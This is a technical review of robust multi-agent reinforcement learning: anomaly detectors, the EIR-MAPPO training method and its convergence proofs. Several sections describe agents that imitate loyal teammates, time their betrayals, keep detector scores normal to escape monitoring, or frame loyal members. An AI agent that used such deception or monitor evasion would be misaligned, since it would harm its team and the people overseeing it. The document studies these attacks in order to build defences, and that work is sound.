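The theory gives no time by which the predictions become correct. A round's surprise can be measured as the logarithm of the probability that the true type gave to robot 2's action, divided by the probability that the defender had forecast for it. If the true type has a prior of 0.25, the total surprise never exceeds log 4, however long the game lasts. In the two-round game, the adversary causes no surprise in the first round. In the second round, which is worth 10, it takes B with certainty after the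 defender gave B a probability of 0.25, so the surprise in that round alone reaches the limit of log 4.

Defenders also don't learn about situations they avoid. Suppose that in the crate game there is a 0.7 chance that robot 2 is an adversary who always lets go, and robot 1 can find out only by lifting. Lifting earns 3 on average and the box earns 4, so a short-sighted robot 1 takes the box every time and never learns whether robot 2 is loyal. Testing robot 2 once loses 1 point on average, but is worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above about 0.36. The planning algorithm that Albrecht and colleagues study makes this calculation automatically because it accounts for how each action would change its later beliefs. However, a patient adversary can pass such a test by lifting the first crate and letting go of a later one.

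The last limit is time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, everything from step 50 onward carries about 0.5% of the total weight in the return, so a guarantee that takes effect after step 50 adds almost nothing to the return from the start. Many episodes end before step 50. One common test game, in which three predators chase a prey, lasts only 25 steps. If identifying an adversary takes 1,900 rounds, the defenders cannot do it within one such episode.

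Changing the learning rule doesn't remove the problem. Albrecht and colleagues also analyse a rule that adds the probabilities of a teammate's past actions instead of multiplying them, which lets it follow types that change during play. The rule is guaranteed to find the right answer if the types never choose the same action and never randomise. An adversary that imitates a loyal teammate breaks the first condition by design. When the conditions don't hold, the rule can fail even in simple cases. If a teammate always plays A, and the only alternative is a type that plays A half the time, the rule settles on a belief of 2/3 in the true type, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would approach certainty.

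### How much harm leaves no trace?

Sooner or later, an adversary has to act differently from a loyal agent to do any damage. Kazari and Dán make this precise for games with observable states and rewards between −1 and 1. Let a compromised agent follow one of two policies while its teammates keep to a fixed reference policy, and let V₁ and V₂ be the team's expected returns. Then

average KL divergence between the two policies ≥ (1 − γ)²/2 · |V₁ − V₂|².

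The average is taken over the states visited under the first policy, with more weight on early ones. Kazari and Dán use the bound to show that attacks of different severity look different. The bound also applies when the second policy is the loyal one, in which case any harm implies a minimum amount of evidence. With γ = 0.9, an attack that lowers the team's return by 5 points must have an average divergence of at least 0.125. Because the bound depends on the square of the loss, halving the harm cuts the minimum evidence to a quarter. The bound also doesn't restrict when the evidence appears, and in the two-round door game all of it arrives with the damage.

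*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) measured this trade-off in simulators. Each agent used a recurrent neural network to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. It scored each action by the logarithm of the ratio between that action's predicted probability and the most likely action's, and raised an alarm when a teammate's average score fell below a threshold. If the network gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, A scores 0 and B scores about −2.2. Such a detector needs neither a prior nor a model of the adversary, because it only checks whether the behaviour fits a loyal agent, but someone has to choose the threshold, which determines the rate of false alarms.

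Attackers that simply minimised the team's reward were easy to catch. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 1 in two StarCraft scenarios and about 0.98 in the predator game and a food-gathering game. On one StarCraft map, with episodes of up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average with almost no false alarms. In the predator game it took a larger share of the 25 steps, because all five actions are about equally likely early in an episode, so none looks suspicious.

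Kazari and colleagues (2023) then trained attackers that knew the detector and earned a bonus for keeping their scores normal. A larger bonus made them harder to detect but generally less harmful. In the food-gathering game, however, an attacker did as much harm as the unrestricted one, and the defenders detected it only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Agents that observe different things may be unable to judge each other, and in a task that needs exact coordination, a small change in one agent's behaviour can ruin the result. For example, a robot that lets go of a crate one second early can ruin a shared lift while behaving almost normally.

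Robots often choose actions from a continuous range, such as how much force to apply. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to such actions by predicting a multivariate Gaussian distribution. An action's score is minus half its squared distance from the predicted mean, measured relative to the predicted spread. If the prediction is right, the average score is −d/2 for an action with d dimensions, whatever the state. The detector looks for a lasting shift in this average using CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the expected score and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative. It runs CUSUM in both directions, so behaviour that is too predictable also triggers an alarm.

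The detection AUC for the most harmful attack was between 0.993 and 0.999 in all four test games. Attacks that shifted the compromised agent's actions only slightly were harder to detect. In a game where ten pistons move a ball, the AUC for such an attack was 0.58, but the attack lowered the team's reward from 229 to 215, while the most harmful attack lowered it to 83. Kazari and colleagues (2025) conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. But in a game where walking robots carry a load, the AUC for the same kind of small shift was 0.67, and the attack did almost a third as much damage as the worst one.

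In these tests, an alarm from any uncompromised teammate counted as a detection. A real team would also have to deal with a traitor that accuses loyal members. Kazari and colleagues (2025) mention the option of requiring alarms from at least two agents, which would stop a single traitor from framing anyone but would delay some detections.

Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, solve a simple version of the game in which an attacker trades harm against secrecy. A mediator, such as a route-planning service, recommends an action to each player in every round. At some unknown moment an attacker starts to falsify the recommendations, and the victim has to detect this from its own payoffs. They derive the attacks that best combine harm and secrecy, and prove that a generalised CUSUM detector is optimal in the limit as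 the penalty for false alarms grows. However, the attacker in this model compromises the mediator rather than a player, and the players' actions do not change any state. They write that no analytical framework exists for the general case of multi-agent learning.

The repeated door game illustrates what such a framework would have to weigh. A CUSUM detector's average delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between false alarms divided by the KL divergence. With one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, it detects an adversary that takes B half the time after about 14 rounds. If the defender always takes A, the team has by then lost about 5 more matches than it would have with a loyal robot 2. An adversary that takes B 12% of the time goes undetected for about 3,300 rounds, and the team loses about 66 extra matches, so the cautious attacker does more damage over a long deployment. In a 25-round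 episode, the team would lose only about half a match to the cautious attacker. Short episodes therefore protect the team from slow sabotage, but not from a single well-timed betrayal.

Some statistical tests also give guarantees that hold at every moment instead of only in the limit. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether observed play in a repeated game fits an equilibrium by placing imaginary bets against it. If the players follow the equilibrium, the bettor's money does not grow on average, so a large gain is evidence of a deviation. The product of the factors 5 and 5/9 from the first example behaves like the bettor's money. If robot 2 is loyal, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Two Bs at the start bring it to 25, which is enough to raise the alarm. If an adversary takes A until the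 decisive round, the product only shrinks, so the test raises no alarm before then.

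## How is such a policy trained, and how did it perform?

A detector only raises an alarm, but a defender also has to act before any alarm, while it is still unsure whether its teammates are adversarial. Li and colleagues train a policy that takes the defender's current belief about its teammates as an input, and a separate network that estimates this belief. Their algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, uses a version of the Bellman equation that includes both the belief and the worst-case adversary.

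### From the Bellman equation to its robust version

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the team takes joint action a in state s and follows its policies afterwards. For a loyal team that sees the whole state, the best achievable values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. On the ramp, where three robots move a cart and the team earns 1 for each metre, three pushes are worth 0.9, counting only the current step.

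Adding a belief turns this value into an average over types, as in HBA, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's planning method for ad hoc teamwork. In the ramp example, robot 1 initially assigns probability 0.6 to a loyal team, and the cart climbs 42% of the time if there is an adversary. Proposing three pushes is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.71.

The robust version replaces HBA's predefined behaviours with whichever behaviour harms the team most. Over a single step, an adversary does the most harm by always braking, which lowers the value to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

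Li and colleagues call the full relation the robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation (Definition 3.1). For a defender i with belief bᵢ, it is

Q(s, a, bᵢ) = max over π of min over π̂ of Σ p(θ | Hᵢ) · Pᵅ(ā | a, π̂, θ) · P(s′ | s, ā) · [ R(s, ā) + γ Σ π(a′ | H′, b′) · Q(s′, a′, b′ᵢ) ].

The first sum is over type vectors θ, executed actions ā and states s′, and the second is over proposals a′. Primes mark quantities at the next step. The minimum is outside the sum over θ here, but inside the average in the definition of the equilibrium. The two forms are equivalent at a single step because the adversary has a separate policy for each θ and can minimise each term separately.

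Evidence is valuable because the updated belief b′ can change robot 1's next action. Suppose robot 1 also controls a winch that raises the cart half a metre whatever the others do, and an adversary always brakes. After a climb, robot 1's belief in a loyal team rises from 0.6 to 0.82, and pushing again is worth 0.79. After a stall, the belief falls to 0.18 and pushing is worth only 0.41, so robot 1 should use the winch. The second step is then worth 0.69 on average, compared with 0.66 if robot 1 pushes whatever happened in the first. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original rule computes the posterior from the real history and holds it fixed while looking ahead, so it would value the second step at 0.66.

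The equation minimises over adversary policies, and the belief b′ also depends on the policy, which can cause errors. In the two-round door game, a match earns 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, and robot 2 is an adversary with probability 0.25. Suppose the defender updates its belief correctly for every adversary policy considered. If the adversary waits, the belief stays at 0.25 and the team expects 1 + 7.5 = 8.5. If it strikes at once, the defender learns robot 2's type in the first round and the team averages 9.5. The equation therefore correctly selects waiting as the minimum.

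Suppose the update rule is held fixed, so that an A leaves the belief at 0.25 and a B raises it to 1. Waiting still gives 8.5, but striking gives 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8.5, or about 7.6, so the minimum is at striking. A real adversary would wait, since waiting leaves the team with 1 point and striking leaves it with 5. The error arises because the equation values the second round at what the defender expects to earn, which is too high when the defender has been deceived.

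### Proposed and executed actions

The equation above values the actions that the agents propose. Li and colleagues define a second action-value function for the actions that the agents carry out after any replacement:

Q(s, ā, bᵢ) = max over π of min over π̂ of R(s, ā) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, ā) · p(θ | H′ᵢ) · π̄(ā′ | H′, b′, θ) · Q(s′, ā′, b′ᵢ).

Here π̄ is the mixed policy the agents actually follow, in which agents of type 0 use the cooperative policy and agents of type 1 use the adversary's policy. The value of a proposal is the average value of the actions that may be executed as a result, weighted by the belief and by Pᵅ.

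On the ramp, the executed actions (push, push, push) are worth 0.9 and (push, brake, push) are worth 0.3, whatever robot 2 proposed. A defender choosing an action needs the value of proposed actions, because it cannot choose what a compromised teammate executes. The value of executed actions is more useful for learning from a finished episode. If robot 2 braked and the cart stalled, the critic can attribute the stall to the brake instead of to the three proposed pushes.

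### Why repeated updates settle down

Repeated updates with the robust equation converge to a single set of optimal values if the sets of states, actions and beliefs are finite and beliefs follow Bayes' rule (Proposition 3.1). The proof shows that the update is a contraction with factor γ, which is also why Mguni and colleagues' game has a unique value.

If the entries of two tables of estimates differ by at most D, they differ by at most γD after both tables are updated. For any given pair of policies, the immediate reward is the same in both tables and cancels out. The values of the next step differ by at most D, averaging cannot increase that difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Choosing the best or worst policy cannot increase it either, because if every option changes by at most γD, so does the value of the best or worst option. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls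 to about 35 after ten updates and below 1 after 44.

A table of values must be finite to be stored. In the repeated door game, every new round produces beliefs that were not possible before, so a table with one row per belief is finite only if the game ends. The proof also holds the history fixed, because the belief and the policies depend on it, so a complete table would need separate entries for different histories.

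A contraction has only one fixed point, so the proposition cannot describe both equilibria of the Hi-Lo game, which have different payoffs. The result applies when a designer maximises over the whole team's policy, or when one agent adapts while its teammates' policies stay fixed, but not when all the agents adapt separately. It also assumes exact updates, which require knowing the true transition probabilities and solving for a maximum and a minimum at every step. Designers training a team of StarCraft marines can do neither, so they have to estimate values with neural networks and improve policies by gradient steps.

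### How the type switches learning on and off

Li and colleagues derive one gradient for the defender's parameters φᵢ and one for the adversary's parameters φ̂ᵢ (Theorem 3.1):

defender: E[ (1 − θᵢ) · ∇ log π(aᵢ | Hᵢ, bᵢ) · Qᵢ(s, ā, bᵢ) ]

adversary: E[ −θᵢ · ∇ log π̂(âᵢ | Hᵢ, θ) · Qᵢ(s, ā, bᵢ) ].

The averages are over the states and executed actions that occur when both policies run together. The derivation follows the standard policy gradient theorem by writing the value of a state as an average of Q under the mixed policy, differentiating, and repeating the step for each later state. Agent i's part of the mixed policy is (1 − θᵢ) times its cooperative policy plus θᵢ times the adversary's policy, and these two weights also appear in the gradients.

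Suppose the type vector on the ramp is (0, 1, 0). Robots 1 and 3 have type 0, so their data from the episode update only the cooperative policy. Robot 2 has type 1, so its data update only the adversary's policy. Its cooperative proposals had no effect on the cart, so learning from them would only add noise. The minus sign in the adversary's update makes an action more likely when it gives the team less than the average value. If robot 2 brakes 80% of the time, the average value is 0.42. Braking gives 0.3, which is 0.12 below average, so the update makes braking more likely.

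If one of four agents is an adversary in half of the episodes, the cooperative policy learns from seven eighths of all agents' experience and the adversarial policy from only one eighth. But the adversary has to stay close to its best response, or the defenders will train against a weak opponent. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges if the adversary learns much faster than the defenders and several other conditions hold.

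### EIR-MAPPO, step by step

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a type vector θ from the prior, which leaves half of the episodes without an adversary.
2. Play an episode. At each step, every agent updates its belief and proposes an action based on it. If one agent is compromised, the adversary's policy replaces that agent's action.
3. Update the adversary's policy with its gradient.
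4. On every fifth or tenth round, also update the cooperative policy, the critic and the belief network.

Li and colleagues first tried to make the adversary learn faster than the defenders by giving it a higher learning rate. In the smallest of their three games, its training could become unstable even at a rate of 0.0005. Rates slightly above the defenders' worked well but needed extensive tuning. Li and colleagues therefore gave both sides the same rate and let the adversary learn from five or ten times as many rounds.

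The critic learns by minimising the standard temporal-difference loss:

( R(s, ā) + γ Q(s′, ā′, b′ᵢ) − Q(s, ā, bᵢ) )².

The paper prints this loss with the signs of both Q terms reversed, evidently by mistake. Minimising the printed version would train the critic to estimate the negative of the return, so the defenders would learn to reduce their return.

The belief network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. It outputs a probability pⱼ that agent j is adversarial. Because the simulator knows the true type θⱼ, the network can learn from the cross-entropy loss

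−θⱼ log pⱼ − (1 − θⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ).

If agent j is an adversary, the loss is about 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency of adversaries among similar histories. In the repeated door game, where a quarter of the episodes have an adversary, 62.5% of the episodes that open with a B have one. The best output after an opening B is therefore 0.625, which matches the result from Bayes' rule, and the network can learn it without being given either type's policy. Kazari and Dán train a recurrent belief network on true types in the same way.

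A separate probability for each agent is enough when there is at most one adversary, because the probability that all agents are loyal is 1 minus the sum of these probabilities. With several adversaries, separate probabilities would not show which agents tend to be compromised together. The learned frequencies also hold only for the prior and the adversaries that appeared in training.

The rest comes from MAPPO. All defenders share one set of policy parameters, and the gradients use advantages (how much better an action was than the average) instead of raw values. A technique called generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes them from the critic's errors:

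Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

With λ = 0, the advantage relies on the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, leaving the actual rewards and the estimate for the starting state. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

This choice matters for an adversary that waits. As the paper defines it, the critic takes the defender's belief as an input but not the true type. It can therefore overvalue a deceived team's position, as the fixed update rule did in the door game, and teach the adversary to strike too early. A λ close to 1 limits this error because the adversary then learns mostly from observed rewards. But learning a betrayal that is rewarded only after many steps still depends partly on the critic's estimates, so defenders may meet fewer patient adversaries in training than they should.

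### Three games

Li and colleagues tested the method in three simulated games. The first is a two-agent matching game that lasts 100 rounds. The game has two states. In one, the team scores if both agents choose the same action, and in the other, it scores if they choose different actions. As in the door game, a defender should coordinate with a loyal partner and choose at random against an adversary.

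The second is Level-Based Foraging, in which four agents gather food on a 12-by-12 grid. Each agent and each item of food has a level, and agents next to an item can collect it only if their combined levels at least equal the item's level. For example, a level 1 agent and a level 2 agent can collect level 3 food together, but neither can do so alone. The third is the StarCraft II battle of four marines against three.

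The matching game shows most clearly why beliefs should help. A pair with no memory can always coordinate, which scores 100 with loyal partners and 0 under attack, or toss coins, which scores 50 in both cases. If half of the episodes have an adversary, both policies average 50. A pair that coordinates until the first failure and then tosses coins scores 100 with loyal partners and at least 49.5 on average under attack, so it averages almost 75 overall. An adversary gains nothing by waiting, because every round is worth the same.

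The experiments compared EIR-MAPPO with six alternatives. MADDPG and MAPPO train without adversaries, M3DDPG and RMAAC are robust methods, and EAR-MAPPO is the ex ante version. The sixth, "True Type", receives the real types as input, which shows how well a policy with perfect beliefs would perform.

Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, then attacked every agent in turn with the same five seeds, giving 5 × N attacks for a team of N agents. For the main test, they froze the defenders' policy and belief network and used PPO to train a new adversary against them. Training this adversary separately kept it from inheriting any bias from the critic in EIR-MAPPO.

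The other attacks were milder or less well informed. In one, an agent acted at random, as a broken robot might. In another, the attacker distorted one agent's observations, at three strengths. Li and colleagues also took adversaries trained against one method and used them against the others. They count 11 attacks in their conference slides.

| Game | Agents | Attacks per adversary type | Highest reward under attack | EIR-MAPPO's mean gain over the baselines |
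|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 2 | 10 | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft II, four against three | 4 | 20 | 20 | 25.45% |

Against the newly trained adversary, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three games. It matched True Type and beat the other methods by large margins. Without an adversary, it did about as well as MAPPO, so the protection reduced its reward little or not at all in ordinary play. The gains in the table are averages over the whole range of attacks. They are smaller in the first two games, probably because the milder attacks did less harm to any method. In the matching game, methods with deterministic policies also sometimes scored higher because their fixed choices happened to match the attacker's.

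In StarCraft, marine squads trained with MAPPO and RMAAC did not learn to retreat out of range at the right moment or to concentrate their fire. The EAR-MAPPO squad sometimes retreated well but split its fire between two enemies. With EIR-MAPPO, two weakened marines pulled back while a healthy one moved forward to shield them, and the squad shot its enemies one at a time.

The policy matched True Type, which suggests that errors in the estimated beliefs do little harm to the team's performance. This does not show that the defenders can recognise a careful adversary, because the main test used attackers that simply minimised the team's reward, the kind that the anomaly detectors of the previous section caught easily. If an adversary is obvious from the start, an estimated belief soon becomes nearly as good as knowing the adversary's true type.

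### Belief or memory?

Comparing EIR-MAPPO with EAR-MAPPO does not fully isolate the value of the belief, because the two methods also differ in memory. In all the MAPPO-based methods, the policy is a feedforward network that carries nothing over from earlier steps. EIR-MAPPO also has a recurrent belief network, but EAR-MAPPO has none, so it can use past behaviour only to the extent that the current observation still reflects it.

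In the matching game, this difference alone could account for the gap between an average of 50 and one of almost 75. A recurrent policy with no explicit belief could also learn to toss coins after the first failure. EIR-MAPPO's advantage therefore shows that evidence about teammates is useful, but not that an agent has to turn it into a probability for each type. Comparing EIR-MAPPO with an ex ante policy that has its own GRU would be a better test.

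The baselines also differ in their underlying algorithms, because M3DDPG needs a critic that estimates the value of actions, whereas MAPPO's critic estimates the value of states. Li and colleagues adapted M3DDPG to games with discrete actions by perturbing action probabilities instead of the actions themselves. They used the largest perturbations that still allowed it to learn full cooperation. MADDPG and M3DDPG choose actions deterministically, which is a handicap in games where a defender may need to randomise, so Li and colleagues advise against building their own method on MADDPG.

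They also saved the version of the defenders that became more robust to the training adversary without losing cooperative reward. Plain MAPPO trains without an adversary, so its ordinary training provides no measure of this robustness.

### How much depends on the settings?

Later work by EIR-MAPPO's lead author raises doubts about several components that the method took from MAPPO. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and power grids. They varied 15 training settings one at a time and exposed the resulting teams to 13 kinds of disturbance.

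Parameter sharing, GAE and PopArt (a method for rescaling the critic's targets) often reduced robustness, and EIR-MAPPO uses all three. Agents that share parameters all follow the same policy, which may make that policy easier to disrupt when a teammate goes wrong. In StarCraft, however, parameter sharing helped, and GAE and PopArt made little difference. The finding is therefore not a strong reason to doubt the StarCraft results, but it is a reason to reconsider these settings before using EIR-MAPPO on a power grid.

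Li, Mao and colleagues recommend giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy, which they found improved both cooperation and robustness. EIR-MAPPO gave the two the same rate. They also recommend saving the best model during training instead of the last one, as the EIR-MAPPO experiments did.

Tuning the settings for each task improved robustness by 34.78% on average, without changing the algorithm. That is more than EIR-MAPPO's mean gain in any of its three games. The figures are not directly comparable, because the later study used other tasks and milder attacks, in which an adversary controlled a single agent's action only 20% of the time. But they show that a difference of 5% or 6% between two methods could come from settings that happen to suit one of them better.

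The two studies also disagree about false observations. EIR-MAPPO withstood them in the earlier tests, but Li, Mao and colleagues write that its policies remain vulnerable to them. They also found that, in general, robustness to altered actions is a poor predictor of robustness to false observations. The number of agents affected may explain part of the disagreement. The earlier tests distorted the observations of one agent, which its teammates can treat as an adversary. The later study also distorted every agent's observations at once, which leaves no agent with reliable observations for judging the others.

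### One adversary in a small team

The main assumption in both training and testing EIR-MAPPO is that a team has either no adversary or exactly one, which stays the same for the whole episode. A belief network trained on such episodes can learn that finding one adversary rules out any others. If two agents were compromised, one could misbehave openly to make the other look cooperative. None of the tests would reveal this weakness. They also provide little evidence about adversaries with aims other than the team's defeat, and Kazari and Dán later found EIR-MAPPO much less robust against some of those.

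Teams of two and four are small enough for each agent to be the adversary often during training. With half of the episodes free of adversaries, each agent in a team of four is the adversary in 12.5% of all episodes. In a team of 50, each is the adversary in only 1%, so the defenders would need many more episodes to face each one as often, unless what they learn from one adversary carries over to others. Sharing parameters should help it carry over when the agents are alike, as marines are, but less when each has its own role.

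Several adversaries at once would add many more threat scenarios. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that approximating or enumerating every scenario takes too much computation and can even reduce robustness. It proposes a training method that optimises worst-case robustness only implicitly, without preparing for each scenario separately.

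## What has been proved about convergence?

EIR-MAPPO trains the defenders and the adversary in the same run, which can produce a cycle in which the defenders adapt to one attack, the adversary switches to another, and the defenders drift back to their earlier strategy. Li and colleagues prove that the updates still converge under six assumptions. Their proof uses two-timescale stochastic approximation, a theory that Vivek Borkar introduced in 1997 for pairs of learning rules that run at very different speeds.

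### From noisy updates to a differential equation

Suppose robot 1 estimates how often the cart climbs the ramp when a certain adversary is on the team, and the true rate is 0.42. After the nth attempt, it moves its estimate x by 1/n of the difference between the outcome (1 for a climb, 0 for a stall) and x. The average move is (0.42 − x)/n, and the rest is noise. Over many attempts the noise cancels out, and the estimate follows the differential equation ẋ = 0.42 − x, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. Every solution of this equation approaches 0.42.

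A stochastic approximation scheme has the general form

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + a(n) · [ h(xₙ) + Mₙ₊₁ ],

where a(n) is the step size, h(x) is the average direction of the update, and M is noise that averages zero given everything that has happened so far. One update corresponds to following ẋ = h(x) for a time a(n). The step sizes must add up to infinity, because otherwise the updates could stop short of their destination. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise dies away. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions. The first million add up to only 14.4, but the sum grows without limit, while the squares never add up to more than 1.65.

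The values must also stay bounded. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to establish this by checking that a related differential equation is stable at the origin.

With two learners, there are two coupled updates:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α(n) · [ h(xₙ, yₙ) + Mₙ₊₁ ]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + β(n) · [ g(xₙ, yₙ) + Nₙ₊₁ ].

Here x is the defender's policy, y is the adversary's policy, and M and N are noise. The ratio of the defender's step size α(n) to the adversary's step size β(n) must tend to zero. For example, if α(n) = 1/n and β(n) = n^(−0.6), the ratio is n^(−0.4), which falls to 0.01 after 100,000 updates. The steps n^(−0.6) also have an infinite sum, and their squares add up to about 5.6. After a million updates, the defender has followed its equation for 14.4 units of time and the adversary its own for about 626.

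The adversary therefore learns against a defender that seems almost stationary, while the defender faces an adversary that seems to have already finished learning. Borkar uses this in his theorem to treat the two equations one after the other. For every fixed x, the fast equation ẏ = g(x, y) must have a single equilibrium λ(x) that attracts y from any starting point. The slow equation ẋ = h(x, λ(x)) must also have a single equilibrium x* that attracts x from any starting point. If h, g and λ are also Lipschitz continuous (a small change in their inputs changes them at most in proportion), the noise has limited variance and the values stay bounded, then x and y converge with probability 1 to x* and λ(x*). In *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Vidyasagar (2026) reanalyzes Borkar's algorithm using martingale theory, the branch of probability that deals with this kind of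 noise.

The door game illustrates the theorem. Suppose robot 1, the defender, knows that robot 2 is an adversary. Robot 1 takes door A with probability q, and robot 2 takes it with probability r. Suppose also that the adversary incurs a penalty of (r − 1/2)² for favouring one door. For any fixed q, the adversary's best response is r = 1 − q. The defender's gradient is 2r − 1, which equals 1 − 2q once the adversary plays its best response. So q rises when it is below 1/2 and falls when it is above, and both robots end up choosing each door with probability 1/2.

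### The six assumptions

Li and colleagues state in Proposition A.1 that policies updated with their two gradients converge almost surely (with probability 1) to an ex interim equilibrium.

Assumption A.1 constrains the step sizes, accounting for how often each side learns. If agent i is adversarial with probability p, the defender's effective step is α(n)(1 − p) and the adversary's is β(n)p. Both must satisfy the usual conditions, and the defender's step divided by the adversary's must tend to zero. In a team of four with Li and colleagues' prior, p is 1/8. With the step sizes above, the ratio is 7n^(−0.4), so by this measure the defenders learn faster than the adversary for the first 129 updates. The ratio drops below 0.1 only after about 41,000 updates. The assumption also fails for any agent that is never compromised, because its adversarial policy is never updated.

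Assumption A.2 requires the action values to be Lipschitz continuous, and Li and colleagues conclude that the averages of these values over a belief are too. This follows if the belief is fixed, but after a rare event, a tiny change in policy can change the belief greatly. Their existence proof has the same difficulty.

Assumption A.3 requires training to visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often. A long run of the matching game can come close to this, but a StarCraft battle has far more states than any training run could visit even once. A policy also stops trying other actions once it settles on one, unless the designer forces it to stay partly random.

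Assumption A.4 requires the errors in the updates to average zero given the past. Li and colleagues count errors in the critic and the belief among these errors. Errors from random outcomes in the environment meet this condition, but those from a critic that consistently overvalues a deceived team's position do not, because they are all in the same direction. Such a persistent bias generally shifts the point the updates converge to.

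Assumption A.6 requires the policies to stay bounded. This always holds in the proof, because the updates apply directly to action probabilities. It may not hold when the updates apply to the weights of a neural network, which can grow without limit.

### A stable equilibrium, by assumption

The strongest condition, A.5, requires every type vector to have a globally asymptotically stable ex interim equilibrium. Policies that start near such an equilibrium stay near it, and policies that start anywhere converge to it.

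No game with two stable conventions can satisfy this. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are both loyal and take door A with probabilities x and y. The gradient is 2y − 1 for x and 2x − 1 for y. If both probabilities start at 0.6, they rise until the robots always take A, and if both start at 0.4, they fall until the robots always take B. Both conventions give the maximum reward, but neither is reached from every starting point. Li and colleagues' own matching game has this structure, and they note its two pure-strategy equilibria.

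Adding adversaries does not restore uniqueness. Suppose half of the episodes have no adversary, each robot is the adversary in a quarter of the episodes, and the policies do not depend on evidence. If both defenders start with the same probability of taking A, they end up always taking A when that probability is above 0.75 and always taking B when it is below 0.25. Anywhere in between, each ends up choosing A or B with equal probability. All three outcomes have the same average return of 0.5.

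The two doors are interchangeable, so a unique equilibrium must treat them alike, with each player choosing either door with equal probability. If A.5 held in this game, a loyal pair would match only half the time. In the experiments, EIR-MAPPO did about as well as plain MAPPO when no agent was compromised, so its agents evidently learned a convention.

Even a unique equilibrium may not be stable. In the door game with a known adversary but without the penalty, the only equilibrium is for both robots to toss fair coins. The adversary's best response now jumps from one door to the other as q passes 1/2, so λ is not continuous, and at q = 1/2 every choice is equally good for the adversary. If both robots follow their gradients at the same speed, their probabilities circle the equilibrium and never reach it. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis,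 Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which gradient descent and another standard learning rule failed to settle at a mixed equilibrium, even in team games with two actions per player.

Proposition A.1 therefore shows that random sampling will not prevent the policies from reaching an equilibrium if the average updates would lead to that same equilibrium from every starting point. Whether the average updates do so in a given game is a harder question, and A.5 assumes that they do.

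### Training with a fixed ratio

Li and colleagues' experiments also did not use the step sizes in A.1. Both sides used the same constant learning rate, but the defenders learned only every tenth round in the matching game and every fifth round in the other two.

With a constant learning rate, the sum of the squared step sizes is infinite and the noise persists, so the parameters at best fluctuate around a solution.

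Li and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced a higher learning rate with more frequent updates, and say this does not violate their proof because the result is the same in expectation. Updating the defenders every fifth round does move them, on average, as far as updating them every round with steps one fifth the size. But the proof requires the ratio of the learning rates to tend to zero, and this schedule keeps it at 1/5.

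With the weighting in A.1, the ratio is 3 × 1/10 = 0.3 in the matching game and 7 × 1/5 = 1.4 in the two games with four agents. By the proof's measure, then, the defenders learned faster in foraging and StarCraft. The practical difference may be smaller, because the Adam optimiser used in training rescales gradients and probably offsets much of the imbalance in data.

In the door game without the penalty, if the defender follows its gradient at a fixed one tenth of the adversary's speed, q can keep swinging between about 0.34 and 0.66. At the ends of the swing, the defender guarantees a match only 34% of the time, although a fair coin would guarantee 50%. With steps of 1/n and n^(−0.6), the defender's swings shrink towards zero, but the adversary keeps going back and forth between the two doors. Li and colleagues also gave the policies a small bonus for randomness, which should damp such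 swings as the penalty did.

A growing interval between updates would come closer to the theory. If the defenders waited n^0.4 rounds before their nth update, they would wait about 16 rounds before the 1,000th and 100 before the 100,000th. The learning rates would also have to shrink.

The proof also assumes that the critic learns faster than either side and is already accurate for their current policies. But in the algorithm, the critic learns only in rounds when the defenders learn, so the adversary changes five or ten times between critic updates.

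The theory applies even less to training with neural networks, because the return can have many local peaks and valleys as the network's weights vary. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* notes that finding a saddle point, where neither side can improve by making a small change, is computationally intractable for general functions of this kind.

EIR-MAPPO may still converge in practice, and its results in three small games suggest that it converges well enough there. But the theorem does not cover the training used in those games, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

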